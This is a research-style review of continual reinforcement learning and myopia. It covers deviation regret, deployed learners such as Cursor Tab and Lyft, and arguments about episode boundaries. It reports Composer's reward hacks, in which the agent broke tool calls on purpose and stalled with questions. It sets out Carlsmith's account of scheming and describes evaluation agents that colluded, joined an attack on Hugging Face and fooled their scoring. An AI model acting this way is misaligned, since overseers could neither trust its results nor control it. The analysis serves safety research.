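| Expected total reward | Estimating it takes many runs from a similar start | Hindsight rationality |
| Episodic benchmarks | They suit methods that rely on the other three | Benchmarks with no reset and no obvious state |

The four support one another, so it is hard to drop just one. For example, a game that restarts has an optimal policy, so researchers who test on such games tend to look for algorithms that find it.

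In a history process, a history h is the full list of the agent's actions and observations so far. An environment is any rule e that gives the probability of each next observation o after history h and action a:

P(o | h, a) = e(o | h, a)

The sets of actions and observations are finite, but the environment may never repeat itself. An MDP is the special case where only the latest observation and action matter.

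The agent compresses its history into one of a finite number of internal states and can represent a set of policies. Its learning rule, σ, picks one of those policies after each history. A frozen agent is one whose learning rule always picks the same policy.

Whatever has happened to an agent so far, the rest of its life is itself an environment. Bowling and Elelimy therefore treat a life as a sequence of environments, one for each step, and judge an agent by how well it does in the ones it actually meets.

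### Deviation regret

A deviation φ is a systematic change to the agent's choice of policy. The simplest kind replaces whatever the learning rule picks with one fixed policy. Deviation regret measures how much the agent would have gained, on average, by applying the change:

regret(φ) = (1/T) Σ [Gₜ(φ) − Gₜ], summed over t = 1, …, T

Gₜ is the expected discounted reward from step t onwards if the agent continues unchanged, and Gₜ(φ) is the same if it applies the deviation φ from then on. Both start from the history the agent actually reached at step t and stop after H steps, when discounting has made later rewards negligible. The discounting restarts at each step, so late worlds count as much as early ones. An agent is hindsight rational for a set of deviations if none of them leaves it with positive regret in the long run, whatever the environment.

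In the A/B world with γ = 0.9, an agent that stays in A forever has a regret of 17 for the deviation "move at once", because moving is worth 27 in every world it meets and staying is worth 10. If the agent moves after a million steps, its regret shrinks towards zero. If B is instead a trap with a reward of 0.5, an agent that falls into it then meets only worlds in which every policy earns the same, so its regret also shrinks towards zero. An agent that stays in A, which is now the better choice, has no regret either. Deviation regret measures how well an agent adapts to its circumstances, including those it has made worse itself.

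Bowling and Elelimy accept that their measure, deviation regret, can't rank agents, because different agents meet different worlds. A rival measure, policy regret, does allow ranking because it compares an agent with the worlds that another policy would have led to, but nobody can observe those worlds in a single life. Deviation regret is easier to estimate, by reweighting the rewards the agent received, as long as the agent keeps choosing its actions with enough randomness. Random actions may do damage in a chemical plant, though they do little harm in a game.

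Most of the field has not followed them. Pan and colleagues still describe continual learning as a series of MDPs, and the benchmarks in their survey score each task by episodic return or success rate. Researchers measure forgetting as the drop in an agent's score on a task between just after learning it and the end of the series. An agent could forget a safety habit in the same way as a skill.

### Why a released agent might keep learning

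Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, apply the history process to systems in commercial use. They call a deployment "measurable" if the agent still receives a reward signal after release but lacks the capacity, time or data to reach an optimal policy. Such an agent should never stop learning, they argue, because its world changes in four ways:

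- The agent's own actions change it. A recommender that keeps suggesting one kind of content alters its users' tastes.
- Outside forces change it, such as the seasons, the market and wear on hardware.
- People change the agent's goals, for example by adding a safety rule.
- Situations arise that training never covered, including rare disasters that the agent treats as impossible.

They exempt tasks that a program can solve outright, since a checkers engine that already plays perfectly has nothing left to learn. But a task that looks fixed can still change. In their simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a frozen policy failed as friction built up, while a continual learner maintained its performance.

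Their first commercial case is Cursor Tab, a code editor feature that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability p, showing the suggestion yields an average reward of 0.75p − 0.25(1−p) = p − 0.25, so the model should show it only when p is above 25%.

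The training method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a version, collects users' responses and updates the model in a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. With the same traffic, users would have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and seen fewer that they didn't want.

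Behdin and colleagues describe Cursor Tab's reward as single-step, although the full version also takes into account further suggestions elsewhere in the code. Cursor Tab learns continually, with no memory break between episodes, but it largely keeps the reward cut-off and so optimises almost as myopically as MONA.

The second case, the ride-hailing company Lyft, needs more foresight, because every match moves a driver somewhere else. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe a system that estimates V(s), the future earnings of a free driver at a given place and time. When a driver takes a trip of duration d from s to s′ for a fare r, the system updates its estimate:

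V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γᵈV(s′) − V(s))

The step size α sets how far each new trip moves the estimate. Idle drivers lower the estimate. Every few seconds, the system uses these estimates to match all waiting riders with free drivers.

Lyft tested the system by switching it on and off for whole cities at a time rather than splitting riders into two groups, because both groups would have shared the same drivers. With the system on, requests that found no driver fell by 13% and cancellations by 3%, while five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at over $30 million a year and introduced the system everywhere in 2021.

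Behdin and colleagues credit these gains to learning during use, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect. Lyft compared the new system with a myopic one, so the gains could have come from looking ahead, which a system with a frozen table of values would also have done. Cursor compared a new model with an older one, not with a frozen copy of the new one. Lyft modelled the problem as a discounted, slightly generalised MDP, so its success does not depend on the new foundations.

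### Language-model agents that learn from their users

In 2026, developers extended the approach to language-model agents that carry out whole tasks. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) trains agents on users' replies and corrections and on the output of software tools, so that an agent can "improve simply by being used". *CLaaS* (2026) collects an agent's live runs, updates the agent's weights (the network's adjustable parameters) and loads the new weights into the running service.

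*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of what can go wrong. Cursor updates its coding agent, Composer, in a cycle of about five hours. It collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions, turns the users' responses into rewards, updates all the weights, tests the new version and releases it if it passes. In a controlled comparison, users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

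Composer also learned two reward hacks. The developers had been discarding examples in which it made a broken tool call, so on tasks where it was likely to fail, Composer learned to make one on purpose to avoid a negative reward. The developers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

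In both hacks, the agent avoided a bad score instead of faking a good one. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes hacking more likely but also harder to get away with, because real users complain and each hack becomes a bug report. That argument holds for hacks that annoy users or change a metric that someone monitors. An agent that learned to flatter users, or to hide mistakes until they had accepted the edit, would produce no complaints. Behdin and colleagues limit their case to reward signals that developers can trust, and Composer's signal needed repair at least twice.

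### Safety training no longer comes last

Developers normally finish a language model's safety training, test the result and freeze it. A 2026 series of forum posts, *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, warns that continual learning ends this practice. The third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, says safety measures lose their "last-mover advantage" because the agent keeps learning after they are applied. An earlier post, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, raised the same concern about alignment research that assumes frozen weights.

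Learning throughout deployment makes tests before release less informative. Testers could build an artificial memory as large as the one an agent would accumulate over months of work, but it is much harder to reproduce the chains of cause and effect in a real memory, where a note written in March may record the result of following a note from January. A continual learner may also pick up dangerous knowledge that developers removed from its training data, and an attacker could supply that knowledge in small pieces that each look harmless.

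In the 2026 conference talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan similarly argues from within continual-learning research that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single static model.

The forum series also suggests three ways an agent's values could drift. First, work may reward bad habits. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and an agent trained on similar incentives might too. Second, an agent that reflects on conflicting goals may replace them with one simpler principle and keep it in memory, much as some people move from everyday morality to strict utilitarianism. Third, values may spread between copies of an agent that share a memory or weight updates.

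The evidence for such drift in deployed agents is thin. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) draws on related findings from ordinary training. Rewarding one model for a "nerdy" personality also made it mention goblins more often, and training models on narrow kinds of misbehaviour has made them misbehave more broadly. In *Perspectives on continual learning*, a small survey of safety researchers from the same forum series, eight of nine respondents expected continual learners to reflect on their goals, but three of seven expected this to cause significant drift in early systems capable of transforming the economy.

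Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how an agent changes as it learns, as well as how it behaves at the start. Before release, evaluators would put copies through many different sequences of experience and record how they change. After release, they would forecast how each deployed copy will change. Testing after every update would be better, but is not feasible when updates are frequent and differ between users. Forecasting may also have basic limits, because an agent's outputs influence what it experiences next, which could make small differences between copies grow.

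### Bounded and legible updates

These problems are more serious for some kinds of update than for others. An update process is bounded if the agent can't drift arbitrarily far from the version developers tested, and unbounded if it can. It is legible if people can read what the agent has learned, as with notes in plain English, and opaque if they can't, as is usual with changed weights. Both distinctions are matters of degree. According to the forum series, unbounded, opaque updates are by far the most dangerous, because people can neither inspect what has changed nor simply delete it.

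*Learning on the Job* (2026) describes a legible design. The model's weights stay frozen, and the system turns feedback on each job into short written insights that the agent can look up later. With corrections from users, the success rate of one model on a customer-service benchmark rose from 0.248 to 0.397. The deployed systems sit at different points on the two scales:

| System | What changes | Can people read the change? | What limits the drift? |
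|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft's matching | Estimated earnings by place and time | Yes, as a map | It affects only which driver gets which rider |
| *Learning on the Job* | Written insights | Yes | The weights stay frozen |
| Cursor's Composer | All the model's weights | Not directly | Tests before each release |

Azagirre and colleagues considered a deep neural network for the driver values but decided it was not transparent enough for such a critical system.

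Legible memory also has problems. An agent could easily spread its learned habits by copying files, without having to steal any weights, and people may read a note without foreseeing its effect. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares agents that learn only through their context, the text the model reads as it works, with agents that also update their weights. Agents that retained experience avoided repeating old searches, but were more likely to skip checks that the current task needed. Adding one form of weight training, with rewards that a program could verify, restored some of the checking, even though weight updates are less legible than text.

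A bound on each step is weaker than it sounds when the steps never end. Suppose that in any situation the updated agent differs from the tested version in its choice of action with probability at most ε. The chance that it departs from the tested behaviour at least once in n steps can then be as high as

1 − (1−ε)ⁿ

At ε = 0.001, this is 9.5% over 100 steps, 63% over 1,000 and more than 99.99% over 10,000. The tested version is a good guide to how the system will behave in a short job, but it can't rule out even one dangerous act in an endless deployment.

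Nobody knows whether bounded, legible updates will be enough for the work people want done. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, another forum post, argues that context and written memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. The researcher Steven Byrnes, whom the forum series quotes, argues that an agent inventing new fields of knowledge would have to change its weights. If he is right, the most capable learners will also be the hardest to inspect.

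### Who decides when the agent changes

Behdin and colleagues answer the safety objection by arguing that "fixed policies are not a viably safer alternative". As the world changes, a frozen policy either gets worse, possibly in dangerous ways, or needs people to step in, which is also risky. A learner could also adapt to new safety rules without being rebuilt. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy that operators can switch to if the learner behaves unexpectedly. They also cite the large literature on safe reinforcement learning as evidence that adaptation and safety are compatible. Pacchiardi and colleagues are less confident in that literature because some of its main tools, such as filters that block unsafe actions, rest on a formalism that does not transfer cleanly to general-purpose models.

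The forum series concedes that developers could quickly retrain an agent that misbehaves in a new situation, and that this may work better than adding another line to its instructions. A fourth post, *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, takes seriously the possibility that good initial training would keep an agent's values stable. It recommends memories in plain language, updates that people can reverse, and safety training that later learning can't easily override.

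The two sides disagree less about whether agents should change than about who should control the changes. Behdin and colleagues count periodic retraining as a form of continual learning, but object that it happens only when people notice a decline and decide to act. They would let the agent choose when and how to update. For the safety side, that human decision is the last chance to test a new version before it acts. Composer still allows this test, but it has to fit into a five-hour cycle. Composer's record supports both sides, since live learning improved the product but the developers had to intervene to stop two hacks.

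An agent that waits for people to approve its updates will sometimes be out of date. In a code editor, neither a delay nor a bad update does much harm. Where a single bad update could do serious harm, delay seems the smaller risk, unless the world is changing so fast that the old version is itself dangerous.

### When the learner never reaches the optimum

Many theorems in reinforcement learning describe the optimal policy. They apply to a real agent only if training brings it to that policy, or close enough that it shares the relevant behaviour. A continual learner may never get that close. In a history process, there may be no fixed optimal policy to approach, and even if there is one, an agent that keeps adjusting will keep moving away from it.

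Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between pausing for an inspection, which gives an average reward of 1, and carrying on, which gives an average of 0.8. The optimal policy is to always pause. Both rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. After each step, the agent learns the reward each option would have given and moves its estimate for that option a fraction α of the way towards that reward. It then picks the option with the higher estimate.

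| Step size α | Steps to close half the gap after a change | Long-run share of inspections skipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 27% |
| 0.01 | 69 | 2% |
| 1/n on step n | As many as the agent has already taken | Falls to zero |

With α = 1/n, the agent converges and the theorem eventually describes it, but by then it hardly responds to change. With α = 0.1, the agent adapts within a few steps but permanently skips more than a quarter of its inspections. In every row of the table, the optimal policy always pauses. Tolerating this kind of error can help a continual learner perform better when its environment changes. Behdin and colleagues cite an experiment by Abel and colleagues in which the world kept switching and a learner with a fixed step size consistently beat one that converged.

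Behdin and colleagues ask researchers to check which properties of standard algorithms still hold when the agent's state no longer captures everything that matters about its history. The usual convergence proofs assume that the state does capture this. Where those proofs fail, Behdin and colleagues hope to recover weaker guarantees, such as limits on regret. They also advise against relying on average reward, because it needs assumptions about communication between states that shutdowns and irreversible failures violate. They suggest deviation regret as one alternative.

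A limit on average regret still allows total harm to grow without limit. If an agent makes √T harmful choices in its first T steps, the average number per step approaches zero as T grows, but the total rises from 1,000 after a million steps to 10,000 after a hundred million.

When an agent never stops learning, theorems about the training signal remain more useful than theorems about the policy that training converges to. MONA's guarantee of finding the best policy does not cover an agent that never converges, but its result on control incentives does, because that result applies to every update.

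## The case that episode boundaries do not limit what agents pursue

MONA's result on control incentives covers only what training rewards. Some researchers doubt that cutting off rewards at the end of an episode reliably makes an agent short-sighted. Training may reward foresight that its designers thought they had excluded, and the agent may end up with goals that extend further into the future than its rewards did. Runs that the designers treat as separate may also influence one another.

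### A prisoner's dilemma against a past self

A program that predicts which news articles people will click on can improve its accuracy by learning more about its readers or by changing who they are, for instance by driving away people whose tastes are hard to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change in a system's data that its own behaviour causes. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm that works well makes collisions rarer and so changes the data it receives.

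The researchers call an incentive hidden if a learning algorithm behaves as though the incentive weren't there. An algorithm that optimises only immediate reward should hide every incentive to change future data, because the change can pay off only later. To check this, they built a test with a single repeated decision, simple enough that an agent would almost certainly find the long-term strategy if its training favoured it. At each step the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on this choice and the one before:

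| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on the last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the last step | 1/2 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here the other player is the agent's past self. Defecting always adds 1/2 to the current reward and takes 1 from the next, so an agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −1/2.

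For an agent with discount factor γ, cooperating lowers reward by 1/2 now and adds γ in discounted reward on the next step, so it raises total discounted reward only if γ is above 1/2. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0 in their test, so a myopic agent should defect, and one that mostly cooperates fails even though it receives more reward. Cooperation represents any sacrifice of immediate reward for later reward that designers meant to rule out.

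Plain policy gradient, which makes an action more likely the more reward it brings, almost never led to cooperation, but population-based training often did. This method trains many learners side by side (here 10, 100 or 1,000) and, every T steps, overwrites the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Each learner still used policy gradient with γ = 0 and was scored only on its reward at the last of the T steps. The learners came to cooperate when the population was large and T was small.

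A prediction task gave the same pattern. A program guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guesses are both 0. Guessing above 1/2 for the second number adds more than 1/4 to its average squared error, but makes the first number exactly 0 on the next step. Ordinary training settled on guessing 0 for both, and population-based training often did not.

Q-learning gave mixed results. A Q-learning agent keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action and takes the action with the higher estimate, except when it explores, which here had a 10% probability at each step. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. In a larger set of 30 runs, 10 showed the same behaviour, which could last for 50,000 steps. But the researchers had biased the agent towards cooperation at the start by giving it one invented memory of defecting for a reward of −1/2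 and treating it on the first step as if it had just cooperated. Without this initial bias, the agent always learned to defect.

### How foresight gets back in

Krueger and colleagues proposed two mechanisms and tested each separately. One is selection over more than one step. A learner that cooperates loses 1/2 on that step and gains 1 on the next, and a procedure that compares learners over several steps counts both. When they replaced the copying step with an outer policy gradient that maximised total reward over the last T steps, agents learned to cooperate only if T was above 1.

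Population-based training produced cooperation even at T = 1, so a longer time frame can't be the whole explanation. The other mechanism is correlation between an agent's past and present choices. If a learner cooperates with a fixed probability c, its expected reward per step is

c − c/2 − 1/2 = (c − 1)/2

where c comes from its previous choice and −c/2 from the current one. Policy gradient with γ = 0 takes the previous choice as given, so it responds only to −c/2 and lowers c. Selection compares whole learners, and a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the last step too. Its average score is (c − 1)/2, which rises with c. In a population of cooperators, a learner that switches to defecting gains 1/2 once, and the procedure may copy it. On the next step it earns −1/2, which is less than any steady cooperator.

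Correlation also explains the Q-learning results. If both previous choices were equally likely, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But an agent in a cooperative spell has usually just cooperated, so when it tries defecting, it earns 1/2 and its value estimate for defecting rises. If that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating, the agent switches to defecting, earns −1/2 from the second step on, and eventually switches back.

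In the cooperating runs, both estimates stayed around −0.07. For cooperating and defecting each to average −0.07, 7% of cooperative steps must follow a defection and 43% of defections must follow cooperation. The agent switches equally often in each direction, so if x is the share of cooperative steps, 0.07x = 0.43(1 − x). This makes x 86%, which is within the observed range of 80–90%.

Some theory suggests that the effect disappears if exploration fades slowly enough. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, studies agents of this type in problems where the reward depends on the agent's policy as well as its action. Driverless cars are a practical case, because other drivers may cut in front of a car more often if they know it is cautious. One of the paper's examples has the same rewards as the table above, but at a different scale.

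Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent's estimates become accurate for every action, its exploration goes to zero and its policy converges, then every action it still takes must be the best one given that policy. Cooperating fails this condition because defecting always earns 1/2 more. An agent that stops trying defection too early can still settle on cooperating, because it never learns that defecting earns more.

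The agent in the Q-learning test never reduced its exploration, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also doesn't cover a continual learner that keeps exploring because its world keeps changing.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping. N learners train in N copies of the environment and move to a different copy at every step, so each learner's reward depends partly on the last choice made by the copy's previous occupant. If a learner cooperates with probability c and the previous occupant cooperates with probability c′, the learner's expected reward is c′ − c/2 − 1/2. With swapping, cooperating lowers a learner's own reward and raises a rival's, so selection favours defecting.

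In population-based training, swapping cut cooperation almost to the level of plain policy gradient, although learners in the smallest population still cooperated up to 20% of the time at T = 1. With swapping, no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time.

The remedy failed in a simulated news recommender with ten user types and ten article types. Showing a user an article increased that user type's interest in the article's topic, and user types with more interest in the top article became more likely to use the service. The recommender learned only to predict the next click.

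The users' tastes drifted by design, but population-based training made both their tastes and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up the whole audience. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%. In less accurate ones, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training.

Copies of the prisoner's dilemma are interchangeable because they differ only in the last choice, but copies of the recommender's audience become less alike over time, so what a learner picks up in one may be wrong in the next. Swapping learners between copies of the audience had no significant effect on the drift under population-based training, and without that training it mainly hindered learning. Real deployments are more like the recommender, since a company doesn't have customers with identical histories to rotate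 its agents among.

These experiments refute the idea that setting γ to 0 is enough to make an agent myopic. They are weaker evidence about language models, because the standard methods for training language-model agents are forms of policy gradient, which passed the tests. The failures also occurred only with a large population or a contrived start.

Developers add a selection step when they compare several versions of a model and release the best. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considers such informal selection much weaker than gradient descent, the usual training algorithm. That is plausible for a model with a few releases a year. A product like Cursor Tab, which gets a new version about every two hours, would go through more than 4,000 rounds of selection a year if each version had to beat the last on some long-term measure.

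### Two meanings of "episode"

Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is a natural-looking unit that developers choose, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, with a reward at the end. Training penalises the agent for ignoring consequences that fall within the incentivised episode, which starts at an action and ends when later consequences can no longer affect the updates to the agent.

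The unit that developers treat as an episode often matches the incentivised episode, but they can't assume that it does. For example, language models learn to predict text one token at a time, so someone might call each prediction an episode. But according to Carlsmith, the design of these networks means that training also rewards computation at one token that helps predict later ones.

In another of Carlsmith's examples, an agent can each day take a reward of 1 or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. Plain policy gradient should learn to take the 1, because it reinforces what works from the day's starting point, regardless of how the agent got there. Carlsmith is not entirely sure of this, because if the agent can't tell good days from bad, a good day brings more reward than expected, and training might at first reinforce the generous policy that led to it. At least for a fixed policy,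 this effect averages out, because a good day reinforces whichever choice the agent happens to make.

### When training never stops

If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivised episode can last at most six months, because no update could have responded to anything later. It may be much shorter. When training never stops, this upper limit disappears, and the length depends on how training assigns credit:

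| Training process | How far ahead it rewards looking |
|---|---|
| Stops after six months | Six months at most |
| Endless, with credit only for the current step | One step |
| Endless, with discounting | No end, but later rewards count for less |
| Endless, with average reward | No end, and late rewards count in full |
| Endless, with one-step credit and selection between versions | As far as the results used for selection |

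Endless training therefore doesn't lengthen the incentivised episode by itself. But a mistake in assigning credit can lengthen it, and without a fixed end date to limit how far, that mistake could reward plans of any length.

The definition of the incentivised episode counts only consequences that have already happened at the time of the update. If an overseer predicts where an action will lead and rewards it accordingly, as in MONA, the incentivised episode stays short. But if the predictions were perfect, the updates would be the same as if the overseer had waited for the outcome. Carlsmith points out that developers could use short episodes in this way to train agents that pursue long-term goals. An agent can therefore plan years ahead even when its incentivised episode is short and training works as intended.

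A frozen agent in deployment receives no updates, so its actions there aren't part of any incentivised episode. What it pursues depends on the goals it acquired earlier.

### Goals that outlast the reward

Boxed Myopic AI calculates its actions directly from the rewards of the current episode, so by definition it has no other goals, but a trained neural network might have others. Carlsmith calls a goal "beyond-episode" if the agent cares about what happens after the incentivised episode ends.

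Suppose training rewards an agent for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. The goals "collect as many coins as possible in ten minutes" and "collect as many coins as possible, ever" can produce the same behaviour, as long as the agent never has a chance to give up coins within the ten minutes for more coins afterwards. Both goals then earn the same reward, so the reward can't determine which one the agent acquires. That may depend on other factors, such as which goal is simpler for the network to represent.

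A goal without a time limit may well be simpler than one with a limit. An agent that has five minutes for each mathematics problem may learn the goal of solving the problem, with no deadline attached. It may also have learned to count in steps or tokens and have no clear notion of calendar time. A user who takes a day to reply uses no tokens, so a goal limited to the next thousand tokens could still extend over weeks.

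An agent might also develop long-term goals through reflection, by organising a jumble of habits and impulses into one lasting aim. Carlsmith compares this with people who come to care about the very distant future through moral philosophy, although evolution can't have selected for effects a trillion years away. The comparison shows that this can happen, but not that it is likely, and Carlsmith notes that many reflective people still choose short-term goals.

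An agent that understands it is in training can protect a long-term goal by performing well. For example, an agent that wants coins for ever has a reason to collect them exactly as training requires, so that its developers don't change its goal before it can act freely. Carlsmith uses the word "scheming" for doing well in training as a way to gain power later. In 2023, Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25% that standard training on long, varied, real-world tasks would produce a schemer, if the model is goal-directed, understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than people.

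However, acting on a long-term goal often reduces an agent's reward. If the mathematics agent spends its five minutes writing an appeal for someone to solve the problem within the next century, it receives no reward, and training weakens whatever led it to do so. Developers can create such cases deliberately by offering the agent a trade of coins now for more coins later and penalising it for accepting. This works best before the agent understands its training, because an agent that does understand might turn down the trade to stop training from changing its goal.

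Similar cases arise without anyone planning them. If several copies of an agent work on the same codebase, and each earns reward only for its own part, a copy that neglects its part to help another loses reward. One advantage of training throughout deployment is that it would supply many such cases.

The effect of this pressure depends on what Carlsmith calls slack, the extent to which training tolerates less than the maximum reward. A firm that dismisses anyone whose profits fall behind soon has a staff devoted to profit, while a more tolerant firm keeps some people with other interests. But even training with very little slack can't remove a goal that would reduce reward only in situations that never arise in training.

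Another objection is that training may not be able to turn a short-term goal into a long-term one, even if doing so would improve the agent's performance. Gradient descent changes a network in tiny steps and follows the changes that increase reward. Caring about the next eleven minutes instead of the next ten gives an agent no reason to scheme, so the first steps toward a much longer-term goal may not increase reward. Carlsmith finds this objection serious but not decisive, because intuitions about what small steps can reach are unreliable in networks with so many parameters. The objection also doesn't apply to goals that had no time limit from the start.

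Endless training makes scheming harder in one respect, because an agent that plans to behave well until training ends would wait forever. To act on its scheme, it would have to escape the training updates or find an opportunity worth taking despite them.

### Notes and messages between runs

Even agents that care only about their own run can form part of a longer process if their runs exchange information. The simplest channel is a file that survives from one job to the next. Writing a useful note takes effort now and helps a later run, so it resembles cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma above. Plain policy gradient does not reward the writer for that later benefit. But if developers keep the notes that led to good results and delete the rest, they select among notes as population-based training selects among learners.

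Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave the writer credit on purpose. They trained a small language model on tasks such as puzzle games and simulated online shopping, with up to three attempts at each. After a failed attempt, the world returned to its starting state and the agent wrote a reflection that it could read on the next attempt. With three attempts, an action in the first earned credit for

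G = g₁ + 0.6g₂ + 0.36g₃

where g₁ is the reward still to come in the first attempt, and g₂ and g₃ are the rewards from the second and third. The training also rewarded each reflection according to the result of the next attempt.

A success on the second attempt was therefore worth 60% of an immediate one, so an agent could use its first attempt to gather information and still be rewarded for succeeding on the second. The success rate was higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 percentage points on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on the shopping task.

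Each attempt still looked like an episode, with its own reward and a world reset, but the incentivised episode covered all three attempts. The foresight was useful here, and the researchers wanted it. Shortening each attempt would do little to make such an agent more myopic, because credit would still carry over from one attempt to the next.

Runs can also exchange information without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with agents that were supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them communicated with one another, and that about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation and summarised it, adds that, according to OpenAI, agents had also been communicating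 this way during training since May.

Any safety argument that treated those runs as separate relied on a false assumption. The incident is weaker evidence of what the agents wanted. METR found that some risked failing their own task to obtain information for the group, which looks like a sacrifice for the sake of other runs. However, many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and stood to gain from a shared way of fooling the scoring system. Some of those that took risks believed they had already disqualified themselves, so they had little to lose. Agents that cared only about their own scores might have done much the same.

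The communication during training could have more lasting effects, depending on how OpenAI assigned credit. Under plain policy gradient, an agent that scores higher by using another's information becomes more likely to look for such information again. An agent that gives information away earns credit only if it gets something useful back within its own run. Some training methods also score each run relative to other runs of the same task, so an agent that helps those other runs lowers its own relative score, much as in context swapping. Training with separate credit for each run should therefore produce agents that take and trade information, but not agents that give it away when doing so lowers their own score.

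### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Researchers could test that prediction by training copies of one model on the same tasks with different reward cut-offs, then offering each copy a chance to give up reward in its own run so that a later run earns more. If copies with a strict cut-off rarely accept, and this holds as models become more capable, the case for keeping episodes becomes much stronger. If they accept about as often as copies with a long horizon, the cut-off is not what limits their goals.

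The experiment would need a control for ordinary helpfulness, since developers train most models to help others. Researchers could compare how much an agent gives up for a later copy of itself and for an unrelated system. The MONA experiments provide only part of this evidence, because they did not measure whether the agents pursued anything beyond the end of a run.

Refusals would be less informative than acceptances. An agent that accepts the trade has shown that it cares about later runs, whereas one that refuses may not care about them or may have recognised the test. Refusals are most convincing from models that don't yet understand their own training, but those models also pose the least danger.

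Developers can more easily find out whether a training process rewards foresight. They can put the whole process, including their rules for choosing between versions and for keeping notes, through a test like the prisoner's dilemma. A failure would reveal an incentive that the value of γ doesn't show, though passing such a small test doesn't guarantee that the process is myopic on real work. To check whether runs are isolated, developers can plant a harmless piece of information in one run and look for it in the others. In a system that never stops learning, they would have to repeat both checks whenever they add a memory feature or change how they choose releases, because either change can lengthen the incentivised episode while γ stays at 0.

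## What step penalties and terminal penalties do when nothing ends

Like the discount factor, step penalties and terminal penalties have effects that depend on how designers arrange the training. A step penalty is a small negative reward on every time step that encourages an agent to hurry. A terminal penalty is a single negative reward for a run that ends badly, as when a robot falls over. Both can lose their effect when runs don't end.

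### A constant added to every reward

Suppose an agent's only rewards are 1 for reaching a goal by a 4-step route and 2 for reaching it by a 10-step route. In a single undiscounted run, the long route is better. A step penalty of 0.2 takes 0.8 off the short route and 2 off the long one, so the short route becomes better.

Adding a constant c to every reward changes the total for a run of L steps from G to G + cL. This can change which policy is best when policies produce runs of different lengths. In this example, the ranking of the policies reverses at a step penalty of 1/6.

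Now suppose that every run starts again as soon as it ends, forever. Huang proves that the average reward per step in such a process is the expected total per run divided by the expected length of a run. Adding c to every reward therefore gives

(E[G] + cE[L]) / E[L] = ρ + c

Every policy's average changes by the same amount, so their order stays the same.

| | Short route | Long route | Better |
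|---|---|---|---|
| One run, no step penalty | 1 | 2 | long |
| One run, step penalty of 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | short |
| Endless restarts, no step penalty | 0.25 | 0.2 | short |
| Endless restarts, step penalty of 0.2 | 0.05 | 0 | short |

With restarts, the agent has a reason to hurry, because a long run delays the next one. In a single run, it has no such reason unless the designer adds one. A step penalty of 0.25, equal to the best average reward available, would make the single run rank the routes as the restarts do, with the short route scoring 0 and the long one −0.5.

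The same invariance holds with discounting. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) points out that adding c to every reward in a continuing task adds c/(1−γ) to every discounted value.

The constant must apply to every step, including those spent resetting. If each reset takes two unrewarded steps, both routes average 1/6 per step. If the constant then applies only while the agent is moving, a penalty of 0.2 favours the short route and a bonus of 0.2 favours the long one.

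A bonus that the agent gets only in certain states is not a constant either. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) study reward functions written by language models and warn that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer runs or delay their end. In an endless task, an agent that gets a bonus for holding a key may hold it forever. Potential-based shaping is meant to avoid this by rewarding only changes in a score that is fixed for each state.

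### Subtracting the average reward

A constant that leaves the best policy unchanged can still ruin training. In an example from Naik and colleagues, an agent cycles through three states, A, B and C, and earns 3 for the step from A to B and nothing for the others, so its average reward is 1 per step. At γ = 0.99, the states have discounted values of 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. The agent can use only the small differences between these values to choose actions, but a neural network also has to learn the large offset they share, and its errors in doing so can hide the differences.

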